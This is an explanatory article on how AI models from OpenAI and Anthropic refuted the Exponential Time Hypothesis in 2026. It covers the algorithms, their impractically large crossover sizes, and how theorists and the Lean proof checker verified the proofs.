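# How complexity theorists reacted when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026

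## What was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and what did the AI systems prove?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a conjecture in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two theorists at the University of California, San Diego, proposed it in 1999. It set a lower limit on the running time of every possible algorithm for a single problem, 3-SAT. For 27 years nobody proved or refuted it, and researchers assumed it in hundreds of papers. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that the hypothesis is false.

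### 3-SAT, P and NP

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some true/false setting of n variables meets every one of a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Take three variables, x, y and z, and these four conditions:

1. x is true, or y is true, or z is true.
2. x is false, or y is true.
3. y is false, or z is true.
4. x is false, or z is false.

Three variables have eight settings, few enough to try them all.

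| x | y | z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | breaks condition 4 |
| true | true | false | breaks condition 3 |
| true | false | true | breaks conditions 2 and 4 |
| true | false | false | breaks condition 2 |
| false | true | true | meets all four |
| false | true | false | breaks condition 3 |
| false | false | true | meets all four |
| false | false | false | breaks condition 1 |

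Two settings meet all four conditions, so the answer is yes. A fifth condition, "x is true, or z is false", would rule out both and change the answer to no. Checking every setting always works, but each extra variable doubles the number of settings. With n variables there are 2^n settings, or about 10^30 when n = 100.

A simple algorithm can do a little better by picking any condition with three variables. Exactly one of the eight settings of those variables breaks the condition, so the algorithm can skip that one and try the other seven, continuing each time with the remaining n − 3 variables. This takes about 7^(n/3) settings, or roughly 2^(0.936n). Cleverer algorithms brought the number in front of n below 0.4. Under ETH, it could not be reduced to zero.

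Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input. Recht (2026) recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* that in 1965 Jack Edmonds had a fast algorithm for pairing off the points of a network, but no word for what made it fast. Checking every possible pairing also gives a correct answer, but it takes too long because the number of pairings grows exponentially. Edmonds called his algorithm "good". Today's equivalent is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning time at most n^a for an input of size n and some fixed number a. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm.

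NP is the class of problems where a yes answer comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the evidence is the setting itself, which a computer can check against each condition in turn. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal, and most theorists expect that they are not.

A reduction translates one problem into another, so that an algorithm for the second also solves the first. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time reduction to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would put all of NP into P. 3-SAT is the standard example. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, describes it there as the prototype from which theorists derive the other NP-complete problems (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

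### The hypothesis and its stronger form

ETH is the conjecture that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn). Cook (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that this claim is about the worst case. Many formulas are easy, which is compatible with ETH because it requires only that every algorithm take that long on some formulas.

The constant c could be tiny, so an algorithm running in time 2^(0.001n) would have been a sensation but would not have refuted ETH, which could still hold with a smaller c. Refuting the hypothesis requires beating 2^(cn) for every c > 0, however small. A subexponential algorithm does this because it runs in time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Examples of subexponential time include 2^(√n) and 2^(n/log n).

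This is also why ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. ETH implies P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, 3-SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm and ETH would be false. Nobody knows how to prove the converse. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, so it would still allow one that runs in time 2^(√n), which is slower than polynomial but fast enough to refute ETH.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, the same problem with at most k variables in each condition. The trick of skipping one bad setting works here too, but it saves less as k grows. With ten variables in a condition, an algorithm skips one setting out of 1,024, and the running time is about 2^(0.99986n). Better algorithms save more, but the saving from every known algorithm still shrank toward zero as k grew. SETH is the conjecture that this is unavoidable, meaning that for every ε above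 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

SETH implies ETH. The proof shows that if ETH is false, SETH is false too. Suppose that for every c above 0, 3-SAT has an algorithm with running time 2^(cn), and take a k-SAT formula with n variables and m conditions.

We can split a long condition into shorter ones by adding new variables. For example, with a new variable u, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or u" and "not u, or c or d". If a or b is true, setting u to false satisfies both conditions. If c or d is true, setting u to true does. If all four are false, no value of u satisfies both. A condition with k variables needs k − 3 new ones, so a formula with n variables and m conditions of at most k variables each becomes a 3-SAT formula with at most n + (k − 3)m variables.

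But the number of conditions, m, can be far larger than n, on the order of n^k, and then the 3-SAT formula has so many variables that a subexponential algorithm for it doesn't help. The sparsification lemma, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proved with Francis Zane, solves this problem. For any small δ above 0, it turns the k-SAT formula into at most 2^(δn) formulas on the same variables, each with at most Cn conditions, where C depends on k and δ but not on n. The original formula has a solution exactly when at least one of these does.

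Each formula in the collection becomes a 3-SAT formula with at most Dn variables, where D = 1 + (k − 3)C. Running the 3-SAT algorithm with c = δ/D takes time 2^(δn) per formula. There are 2^(δn) formulas, so the total time is 2^(2δn), apart from much smaller factors. With δ = 1/4, that is about 2^(n/2) for every k. SETH is the hypothesis that no such uniform saving exists, so it is false too.

### How a hypothesis became a tool

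Computational Complexity dates ETH to a 1999 paper by Impagliazzo and Paturi that built on their work with Zane. The hypothesis addressed a gap in the theory of NP-completeness. Showing that a problem is NP-complete gives a reason to think it has no polynomial-time algorithm, but no reason to expect one superpolynomial running time over another. Someone with an algorithm that takes 2^n steps still wouldn't know whether to keep looking for one that takes 2^(√n).

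Researchers could use ETH to answer questions of that kind for problems that look nothing like 3-SAT. They did this by proving conditional lower bounds, which show that a problem is hard if some unproved hypothesis, such as ETH, is true. To prove one from ETH, they reduced 3-SAT to the problem of interest and kept track of how much the input grew. If that problem had too fast an algorithm, 3-SAT would have one too, which would contradict ETH.

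A 3-SAT formula can be turned into a case of Clique, the problem of finding a large set of points in a network (a graph, with points called vertices and links called edges) such that every two of them share an edge. For a formula with m conditions, we draw up to three vertices per condition, one for each way of meeting it, such as "x is true" or "y is false". We join two vertices if they belong to different conditions and do not contradict each other. A clique of m vertices then contains one way of meeting each condition, with no contradictions, so it gives a solution to the formula.

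The graph has at most 3m vertices. By the sparsification lemma, it is enough to consider formulas where m is at most a constant times n, so the number of vertices is proportional to n as well. An algorithm for Clique that was subexponential in the number of vertices would therefore give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. The number of edges can grow like n², so the same reduction gives only a square root in the exponent when the bound is stated in terms of edges. Computational Complexity lists both bounds. If ETH is true, Clique takes time 2^(Ω(n)) on graphs with n vertices and 2^(Ω(√e)) on graphs with e edges, where Ω means "at least some fixed fraction of".

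Researchers could also use the hypothesis to show that a simple method was close to the best possible. For example, one can find a clique of k vertices in an n-vertex graph by trying every set of k vertices, which takes time about n^k. If ETH were true, no algorithm could do it in time f(k)·n^(o(k)) for any computable function f. The exponent would have to grow in proportion to k, so trying every set would be essentially optimal.

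SETH gave sharper results, including for problems in P. One of these is Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of deciding whether any two of N vectors have inner product zero. Comparing every pair takes about N² steps. A k-SAT formula can be reduced to this problem by splitting its n variables into two halves and listing all 2^(n/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one coordinate for each condition, which is 0 if the setting meets the condition and 1 if it does not. A vector from one half and a vector from the other have inner product zero exactly when every condition is met by at least one of the two settings, which means that together they solve the formula. With N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm taking N^(2−ε) steps would solve k-SAT in time about 2^((1−ε/2)n) for every k, contradicting SETH. SETH therefore implied a lower bound of nearly N² steps for Orthogonal Vectors.

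Researchers applied the method in graph theory, computational biology and computational geometry, according to Самойлова's report for the Russian science magazine N + 1, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026). *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, estimates that hundreds of papers start from ETH.

### October 2026

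Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that both companies say they made the core discovery on the same day, 16 October 2026. Voss and Самойлова both describe the two discoveries as independent.

Before going public, OpenAI told Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams about its proof. Their letter to colleagues in theoretical computer science, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, opens by reporting "a claimed refutation" and OpenAI's plan to release the documents. It warns that their names may come up in connection with the release. The letter began the open review of the proof that the three organised (the examination, from here on) and invited others to take part.

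OpenAI publicly announced the ETH result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, alongside a result in harmonic analysis connected with the Kakeya conjecture and one in quantum field theory. Unusually for the announcement of a theorem, the company described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still had to become scientific understanding. It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study each result, and the experts recommended a different release strategy for each.

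Anthropic released its own paper later the same day. Both companies also published versions of their proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's paper names the company's model Claude as its sole author and states that Claude found the core algorithm with no human intervention. The available account of OpenAI's work is less definite. Самойлова credits an internal model of the company, and Voss writes that both companies' systems produced their proofs without human prompting "at the final step", which leaves room for human direction at earlier steps, such as choosing the problem.

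Human theorists quickly reworked the argument. By 28 October, when Fortnow wrote about the result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that gave up some speed for simplicity. A month later, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) pointed to a simpler refutation than the two the companies had published.

### The theorem

OpenAI's paper proves the following, as Computational Complexity states it. For every fixed k, there is an algorithm that takes a k-SAT formula with n variables and m conditions, decides whether it has a solution, and counts its solutions, in time

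(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The notation O(·) hides a constant factor, so O(1) stands for some fixed number and the first part of the expression is polynomial. This part covers the routine work of reading and rewriting the formula. It doesn't affect whether ETH holds, because for fixed k a formula has at most polynomially many different conditions, and any polynomial is tiny beside 2^(cn).

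The refutation depends on the second part, whose exponent is n multiplied by a constant and by the fraction log log n / √log n. As n grows, the numerator grows more slowly than the denominator, so the fraction goes to zero. For any c above 0, the exponent is therefore below cn for all large enough n. This means no constant c satisfies ETH, so the hypothesis is false.

The fraction goes to zero extremely slowly. It is still one half when n is 2^256, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the paper's own parameters that on any input a computer's memory could hold, the algorithm tries every setting.

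Refuting ETH also refutes SETH, because SETH implies ETH. The theorem also refutes SETH more directly, without the sparsification lemma. It gives a subexponential algorithm for k-SAT for every k, and for any ε below 1, such an algorithm runs faster than 2^((1−ε)n) once n is large. SETH requires some k for which no algorithm is that fast.

The theorem proves more than was needed to refute ETH. ETH was a claim about deciding whether a solution exists, but the algorithm counts the solutions. For the four conditions in the table above, it would return the number 2, while a decision algorithm would return only "yes". Counting can be much harder than deciding. When each condition involves at most two variables, polynomial-time algorithms for deciding have existed for decades, but nobody has one for counting. Szeider adds that the algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices and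 has no chance of error. The bound in OpenAI's Lean version is slightly weaker than the paper's but still subexponential, so it also refutes ETH.

Anthropic's algorithm also solves 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), as Voss reports. Either paper alone would have been enough.

P versus NP remains open, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* the day after the announcement. The new running time is subexponential but still vastly larger than any polynomial, so 3-SAT may still have no polynomial-time algorithm.

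The speed-up also does not carry over to every other problem in NP, even though they all reduce to 3-SAT, because the reduction can make the input much larger. Take the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities. A natural translation into 3-SAT has a variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, which makes n² variables. The new algorithm's exponent would then be somewhat below n², while the best existing algorithm for Traveling Salesman already runs in roughly 2^n time. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that the result gives nothing new for Traveling Salesman or for Subset Sum, which asks for numbers in a list that add up to a given total. He adds that 3-SAT would need a much faster algorithm, with running time 2^(n^o(1)), before every problem in NP became subexponential. The exponent in that running time grows more slowly than n^a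 for every fixed a above 0, whereas the one in OpenAI's theorem is only barely smaller than n.

However, Bernardo Subercaseaux observed within days that the new algorithm brings a small general gain of another kind. A nondeterministic machine is a theoretical device that can guess as it runs and succeeds if any sequence of guesses works. An ordinary machine can simulate T of its steps by trying all the guesses, which takes time 2^(O(T)). For Turing machines with several tapes, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the new algorithm reduces this to 2^(O(T(log log T)³/√log T)). Every problem in NP therefore gets a slightly faster exhaustive search when time is measured in terms of T rather than the number of cities or variables.

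## How does the refutation work, as theorists explained it?

Neither company's proof was easy to read. OpenAI's is sixty pages long. A Claude model found the core of Anthropic's proof in 14 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), and staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. Even so, the preprint site Hexagon labels Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) "Primarily AI-generated text" and lists human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

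Several theorists responded by rewriting the argument for human readers. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow suggested starting with Ryan O'Donnell's exposition. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explained the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper to readers who know little beyond what a satisfiability problem is. They assumed the proof was correct and asked how it works and how much it gains.

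### Counting by splitting

The algorithm counts solutions. It first represents true as 1 and false as 0, and turns each condition into a polynomial that equals 1 when a setting meets the condition and 0 when it doesn't. For "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the polynomial is 1 − (1 − x)·y·(1 − z), which is 0 only when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. The product of the polynomials for all the conditions is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other setting, so adding up this product over all 2^n settings gives the number of solutions.

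That sum has 2^n terms, so it saves no work yet. It would be much shorter if the variables fell into groups and no condition involved variables from more than one group. With 100 variables in two such groups of 50, we could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100.

Hard formulas don't split like this. In a random formula, a large share of the conditions involve variables from different groups, however we choose the groups.

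### A formula that changes with T

OpenAI's algorithm builds a family of related formulas, one for each value of a number T, rather than working on the hard formula directly. It replaces a variable in a condition with a mixture of variables whose weights depend on T. At T = 0, every mixture is just the original variable. At certain other values of T, some variables drop out of some conditions, and the formula splits or nearly splits.

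The sum of products is now a polynomial in T, written H(T). We want H(0), but computing it directly takes a lot of computation. The algorithm instead computes H at values of T where the formula splits, then works back to T = 0.

Dias and Lima show this on an instance with three variables, two conditions ("x or y" and "y or z"), and five solutions. The two conditions share y, so the variables don't split into groups. They replace y with (1 − T)y + Tz in the second condition only. This gives the following polynomials for the eight settings:

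| x | y | z | First condition | Second condition, changed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − T | 1 − T |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − T | 1 − T |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to H(T) = 5 − 2T, which is 5 at T = 0, as it should be. The algorithm has to find this 5 without going through the whole table.

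At T = 1 the mixture is just z, so the second condition becomes "z or z", which no longer contains y. The variables split into {x, y} and {z}. Three settings of x and y satisfy "x or y", and one setting of z satisfies "z or z", so H(1) = 3 × 1 = 3.

One point doesn't determine a line, so we also need the slope at T = 1. Only the second polynomial depends on T, and its rate of change is (z − y)(1 − z). Since z(1 − z) is 0 whether z is 0 or 1, this equals −y(1 − z). This again mixes variables from both groups, but it is a product of one factor from each, so we can still count the groups separately. Two settings of x and y have y = 1 and satisfy "x or y", and one setting of z has z = 0, so the slope is −(2 × 1) = −2. The line's value is 3 at T = 1, so at T = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5.

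### From three variables to n

For a large formula, H is a polynomial of high degree, and determining a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 points. Fewer points are enough if the algorithm also knows the derivatives at each one (the slope, the rate of change of the slope, and so on). This technique, called Hermite interpolation, keeps the number of T values small, but the higher derivatives take a lot of computation.

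To keep the degree low, the algorithm first rewrites the formula so that each variable occurs in at most three conditions. It begins with sparsification, which splits the formula into several formulas. In the version stated in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), no solution belongs to two of these formulas, so their numbers of solutions add up to the original number. Next, the algorithm replaces a variable that occurs in s conditions with s copies, one for each condition. It adds the conditions "if copy 1 is true, so is copy 2", "if copy 2 is true, so is copy 3", and so on, back to copy 1. All the copies must then be equal, and each occurs three times, once in its old condition and twice in the new ones.

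In a hard formula, no single value of T removes every link between groups, so the algorithm lets the conditions in one group depend on a few summaries of the other groups, such as how many variables in group 3 are true. Once the value of every summary is fixed, the groups are independent. For each combination of summary values, the algorithm counts each group separately and multiplies the counts. It then adds up the products.

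The algorithm then has three kinds of work to do at each value of T. Suppose it needs q derivatives and there are r groups of at most 2n/r variables each.

| Work | Number of cases | Exponent, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Counting inside one group | every setting of 2n/r variables | n/r |
| Going through the summaries | every combination of about n/(r log n) summaries, each with a small power of n possible values | n/r |
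| Computing the derivatives | every set of at most q variables | q log(n/q) |

The costs pull against each other. Smaller groups need more summaries, and fewer values of T need more derivatives. Most of the difficulty in OpenAI's proof lies in a construction that keeps all three small together. It uses about log n / log log n values of T, and r ≈ √log n / (log log n)² groups. The weights in the mixtures are polynomials of degree about √log n, which gives H a degree of at most about 3n√log n. Dividing that degree among the values of T leaves

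q ≈ 3n · log log n / √log n

derivatives at each. So q is a shrinking fraction of n. The ratio n/q is a little below √log n, and its logarithm is at most about half of log log n. Multiplying by q gives an exponent proportional to n(log log n)² / √log n for the derivatives. Putting the value of r into n/r gives the same expression for the other two costs.

The fraction (log log n)² / √log n goes to zero as n grows, so at this step the running time falls below 2^(cn) for every c above 0 and ETH fails. Repeating the work for each value of T multiplies the running time by less than log n, which is too little to change this result.

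The formula for r also shows why the method is useless at ordinary sizes. With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constants, r is below 1 for every n between 16 and 2^65536. The algorithm needs at least one group, and with only one it tries every setting. Szeider calculates that with the paper's actual parameters, this continues until n reaches 2^(10^10).

Dias and Lima prove a limit on how much can be saved by cutting more links at each value of T. A variable's weight in its own condition is 1 at T = 0 and must be 0 wherever the link is cut, and a low-degree polynomial is zero at only a few points. Raising the degree allows more cuts but also raises the degree of H. They conclude that this form of the method takes time at least 2^(c√n), for some constant c > 0, on almost all random 3-SAT formulas with more than three conditions per variable. The limit doesn't cover two other versions of the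 algorithm in OpenAI's paper.

### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's algorithm instead reduces counting to a single problem, which Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calls the clique sum. The problem has K nodes, and every two of them are joined by an edge that carries a string of bits. Each node has a table with a number for every combination of strings on its edges. Each way of filling in all the strings therefore picks out one number from each table, and these K numbers are multiplied together. The clique sum is the total of these products over all the ways of filling in the strings.

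A node can represent a batch of conditions, and an edge can represent the variables that two batches share. If each table contains 1 where the bits meet every condition in its batch and 0 elsewhere, the total is the number of solutions. With three nodes, the tables are matrices A, B and C, and the clique sum is the sum of the diagonal entries of ABC, so fast matrix multiplication is already faster than trying every string.

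For large K, the algorithm works in levels. The string on an edge must be the same at both of its nodes, and we can write this requirement as an equality test. The algorithm rewrites the product of many equality tests as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, where each term takes little computation to evaluate in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and does the same to the merged network.

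Each level squares the number of nodes, K, and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant, which is 1/√2 in the version Majdoddin analyses. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit falls like 1/√(log K). The √(log n) in Anthropic's bound comes from this. The log log n in the general bound comes from sparsification, which leaves formulas with a growing number of conditions per variable.

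### Why the simpler proofs are slower

OpenAI's own paper contains several algorithms of increasing speed, and each of them refutes ETH. Applying the method above directly to the conditions of a general 3-SAT formula gives an exponent proportional to

n(log log n)⁴ / (log n)^(1/6).

The paper reaches n(log log n)² / √log n for all formulas by replacing the conditions with parity checks, equations that test only whether an even number of conditions in a list fail. It builds these checks from error-correcting codes. An appendix removes one more factor of log log n with a different technique, which combines small tables of numbers along a network and more closely resembles Anthropic's. The result is the theorem the company announced.

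The weakest of these exponents gives no practical speedup. If we ignore its hidden constant and use base-2 logarithms, it drops below n only at about n = 2^(2^180). But ETH is a claim about all sufficiently large n, so an exponent that falls below cn at 2^(2^180) refutes it as completely as one that does so at 2^100. A proof meant only to show that ETH is false can therefore leave out the codes and networks and their analysis. O'Donnell and Kintali both accepted a slower algorithm to keep the argument simple.

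Refuting the original form of ETH requires even less. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), a paper about replacing ETH with another assumption, explains that it is enough for an algorithm with running time 2^(cn) to exist for each c above 0. There doesn't have to be a single algorithm with a subexponential running time, or a known procedure for getting the algorithm from c. A proof can therefore fix c at the start and choose everything else to suit it.

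The simpler refutation that Cook reported on 28 November is an 18-page paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as "an alternative elementary and self-contained proof". An elementary proof avoids advanced machinery, though it may still be hard, and a self-contained one doesn't rely on theorems proved in other papers. Cook gives no running time for their refutation. It came within five weeks of the announcements of the first proofs, which AI systems had found. Mazor and Pass say they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions, and that the main ideas are their own.

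### The size of the saving

The exponent in the announced theorem is a constant times n · (log log n / √log n). With base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1, the fraction takes these values.

| n | log log n | √log n | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2^100 (about 10^30) | 6.64 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 2^10000 (about 10^3010) | 13.29 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 2^1000000 (about 10^301030) | 19.93 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

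With a constant of 1, the bound equals brute force at 65,536 variables and is lower for larger n. Older algorithms already solve 3-SAT in less than 2^(0.4n) time, and the new exponent does not fall to 0.4n until n is about 2^500. Brunner and colleagues describe the exponent as n^(1−o(1)), meaning that for large enough n it stays above n raised to any fixed power below 1. At n = 2^10000, for example, n^0.99 is n divided by 2^100, while the new exponent is about n divided by 7.5.

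The constant is not 1, and small increases in it greatly raise the number of variables at which the bound overtakes brute force. Dias and Lima, using natural logarithms as OpenAI's paper does, calculated that number as about 10^32 for a constant of 2, 10^126 for 3, and 10^3517 for 10.

OpenAI's paper states no constant, so they traced one through the proof in its appendix. For formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable, the running time that the proof guarantees stays above 2^n until there are more than 2^(10^9) variables and conditions in total. Szeider found from the same appendix that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. This much lower figure is compatible with the first, because it marks where the algorithm stops using exhaustive search, and the proof doesn't guarantee anything faster than exhaustive search until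 far beyond that.

Voss gives a crossover point of 10^10000 variables for Anthropic's algorithm and attributes it to the company's own analysis. That number is about right for formulas with exactly as many conditions as variables, for which Majdoddin puts the crossover at about 2^33858 conditions, or 10^10192. Tulsyan had independently reached the same figure the day before, in a comparison with exhaustive search. Majdoddin also cites a more modest remark from Anthropic's paper, which puts the crossover above log m = 8000, where m is the number of conditions. That is about 10^2400 conditions if the logarithm is to base 2.

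The figure of 10^10000 is for an easy case and is far too low in general. At 4.26 conditions per variable, close to where random 3-SAT formulas go from mostly having solutions to mostly having none, the crossover is at 2^552040 conditions. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that it is at 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, a number with more than 600 billion digits.

These sizes follow from the square root. If the exponent is Cm/√log m for some constant C, it falls below m when log m exceeds C². The crossover is at m = 2^100 for C = 10, 2^10000 for C = 100, and 2^33858 for C of about 184. In Anthropic's recursion, halving the exponent takes two more levels, which raise the number of nodes to its fourth power.

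Better engineering lowers the crossover but does not make the algorithms usable. Majdoddin, who wrote the paper with Anthropic's Claude models, tightened the recursion at every step and brought the crossover for the easy case down from 2^33858 to about 2^420. The same work gave a crossover of 2^(8.6 × 10^9) for general 3-SAT. Majdoddin then proved a limit in a simplified model that keeps only the main term of the running time. In that model, no algorithm that merges nodes in the grid pattern of every known construction can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, whatever its constants. A usable version would need a new idea. Majdoddin notes that both companies state explicitly in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

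### A faster simulation of guessing

Subercaseaux's faster simulation of nondeterministic Turing machines, which O'Donnell's exposition also mentions, soon improved. The exponent in its first form contained a factor of (log log t)³, where t is the number of steps. On 10 November Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, removed that factor:

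NTIME[t] ⊆ DTIME[2^(O(t/√log t))].

The left side is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in t steps, and the right side is the class that an ordinary machine can solve within the time shown in brackets.

Translating the machine's run into a 3-SAT formula and solving it isn't enough to prove the theorem, because the best known translation needs about t log t variables. With that many variables, the new algorithm's exponent is about t log t / √log t, or t√log t, which is worse than the exponent of t from trying all the guesses.

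Strassle and Subercaseaux avoid the loss by cutting the run into segments of b steps and each tape into blocks of b cells. An old result of Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant lets them assume that the machine's head on each tape stays inside one block during a segment. Between segments, each head moves one block left, moves one block right or stays put. A two-tape machine that runs for 1,000 steps in segments of 100 has nine boundaries between segments, so there are 3^18 possible patterns of movement, about 390 million. That is far fewer than the 2^1000 possible sequences of guesses, and few enough for the simulation to try every pattern.

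Fixing the pattern determines which earlier segment last worked on the block that the current segment reads. Each segment can then have its own small formula, which shares variables with the formulas of the segments it depends on. The log t factor in the translation becomes log b, because each small formula covers only b steps. With b = √log t, there are 2^(O(t/√log t)) patterns, each giving a combined 3-SAT formula with about t log log t variables. Solving them all takes time 2^(O(t log log t/√log t)).

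Strassle and Subercaseaux skip the translation into 3-SAT to remove the last log log t. They show that both companies' methods also work when each condition is a whole circuit with many inputs, and they turn each segment of the run into one circuit.

Richard Lipton had conjectured that for every ε above 0, time 2^(εt) is enough for such a simulation. Earlier work had only lowered the constant c in a bound of 2^(ct), but the new theorem proves a stronger bound than Lipton conjectured. For single-tape machines, results from the 1960s and 1970s gave 2^(O(√t)), but nobody knows how to extend them to several tapes.

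The proof also had to use the details of how machines compute. Theorists often test a conjecture by giving every machine an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers some fixed question in one step. Lipton's conjecture is false for some oracles, and even for an oracle chosen at random, so an argument that would work with any oracle could not have proved it.

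## How was the proof checked, and how sure were theorists?

A reader can follow the idea behind an algorithm and still miss an error in one of its steps. While theorists rewrote the argument, Lean checked the formal versions of both companies' proofs, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams organised the examination of OpenAI's. A month after the announcements, Lean had accepted both, but the examiners had not reached a verdict.

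### What Lean leaves to the reader

A Lean file contains a formal statement and a proof of it. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, theorems already proved, and a few axioms. This is a stricter test of sixty pages of running-time estimates than any human referee could apply. But the kernel doesn't check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, so a person still has to do that.

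A theorem statement written in Lean can look right and still be wrong. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written Lean proofs, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The file still compiles because the statement is meaningful, even though it is false.

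Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that mistake as soon as they started. The post's author applies this reasoning to another AI-written formalization, of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. The author considers the AI system's success in proving the theorem by far the best evidence that those definitions are right.

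This argument is weaker for ETH, where a mistake in the formal statement could make the theorem easier to prove. The statement has to define a computer and what counts as one step. Theorists have known since the 1970s that a machine able to add, multiply and divide numbers of any length in a single step could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. If the definition allowed such steps, Lean could accept a correct proof of a theorem that has no bearing on ETH. So a person needs to read the definitions even after Lean accepts the proof.

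### OpenAI's formal statement

OpenAI's Lean theorem is about counting the solutions of k-SAT formulas in a fixed encoding. Popular AI read the company's notes on it the day after the announcement. The theorem bounds the running time by a polynomial in the length of the input, multiplied by

2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n).

It also limits the machine to a polynomial amount of tape. The paper's bound has log log n where this one has its square.

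The extra factor makes a large difference for any given number of variables, n. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the paper's exponent falls below n once n exceeds 65,536, while the Lean exponent does so only once n exceeds 2^65536. The Lean exponent still falls below cn for every c above 0 once n is large enough. For example, it is n/64 when n is 2^(2^32). Lean has therefore checked that ETH is false, but not that the algorithm is as fast as OpenAI announced.

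OpenAI's earlier work shows why someone had to check this particular statement. Three weeks before the ETH announcement, the company had released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with some Lean code. Xena Project counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that it covered more.

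Lean had already checked the ETH proof, but it could not check whether the formal statement expressed the intended result. Szeider, a complexity theorist at TU Wien, checked OpenAI's Lean statement within a day, on 27 October, and found that it correctly stated the intended result, with the weaker bound. Szeider explicitly did not judge the proof.

A month later, the fullest press account of the checking, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI doesn't name anyone who compared its formal statement with its paper. The article doesn't mention Szeider, whose note supplies much of the missing information.

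### Anthropic's formal statement and the replications

Anthropic's Lean proof covers its paper's main theorem, so the two establish the same bound. The weak point was the check that the Lean version matched the paper, which Anthropic left to AI models. According to Novaknown, the company's paper describes the Lean proof as "reviewed by other instances of the same models" that wrote it. According to an appendix, no person was known to have checked the match when the paper came out.

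Lean's kernel, an ordinary program, checked the steps of the proof. Copies of Claude judged only whether the formal theorem and the printed one agree, so the article's headline makes the problem sound worse than it was. Their role is still a weakness, because a model that misreads a definition while writing it may well misread it again while reviewing it. Anthropic said openly that no machine checks that the two theorems match, and kept the file with the formal statement short so that readers could check it themselves.

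Totó Busnello, a volunteer, took up the invitation. Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand and reported on the ETH discussion blog, where the examination's organisers also post. Such a reading can catch a definition that makes no sense or a condition that makes the theorem trivial. But Busnello did not compare the statements with the papers, so the reading can't show that the paper and the Lean file contain the same theorem.

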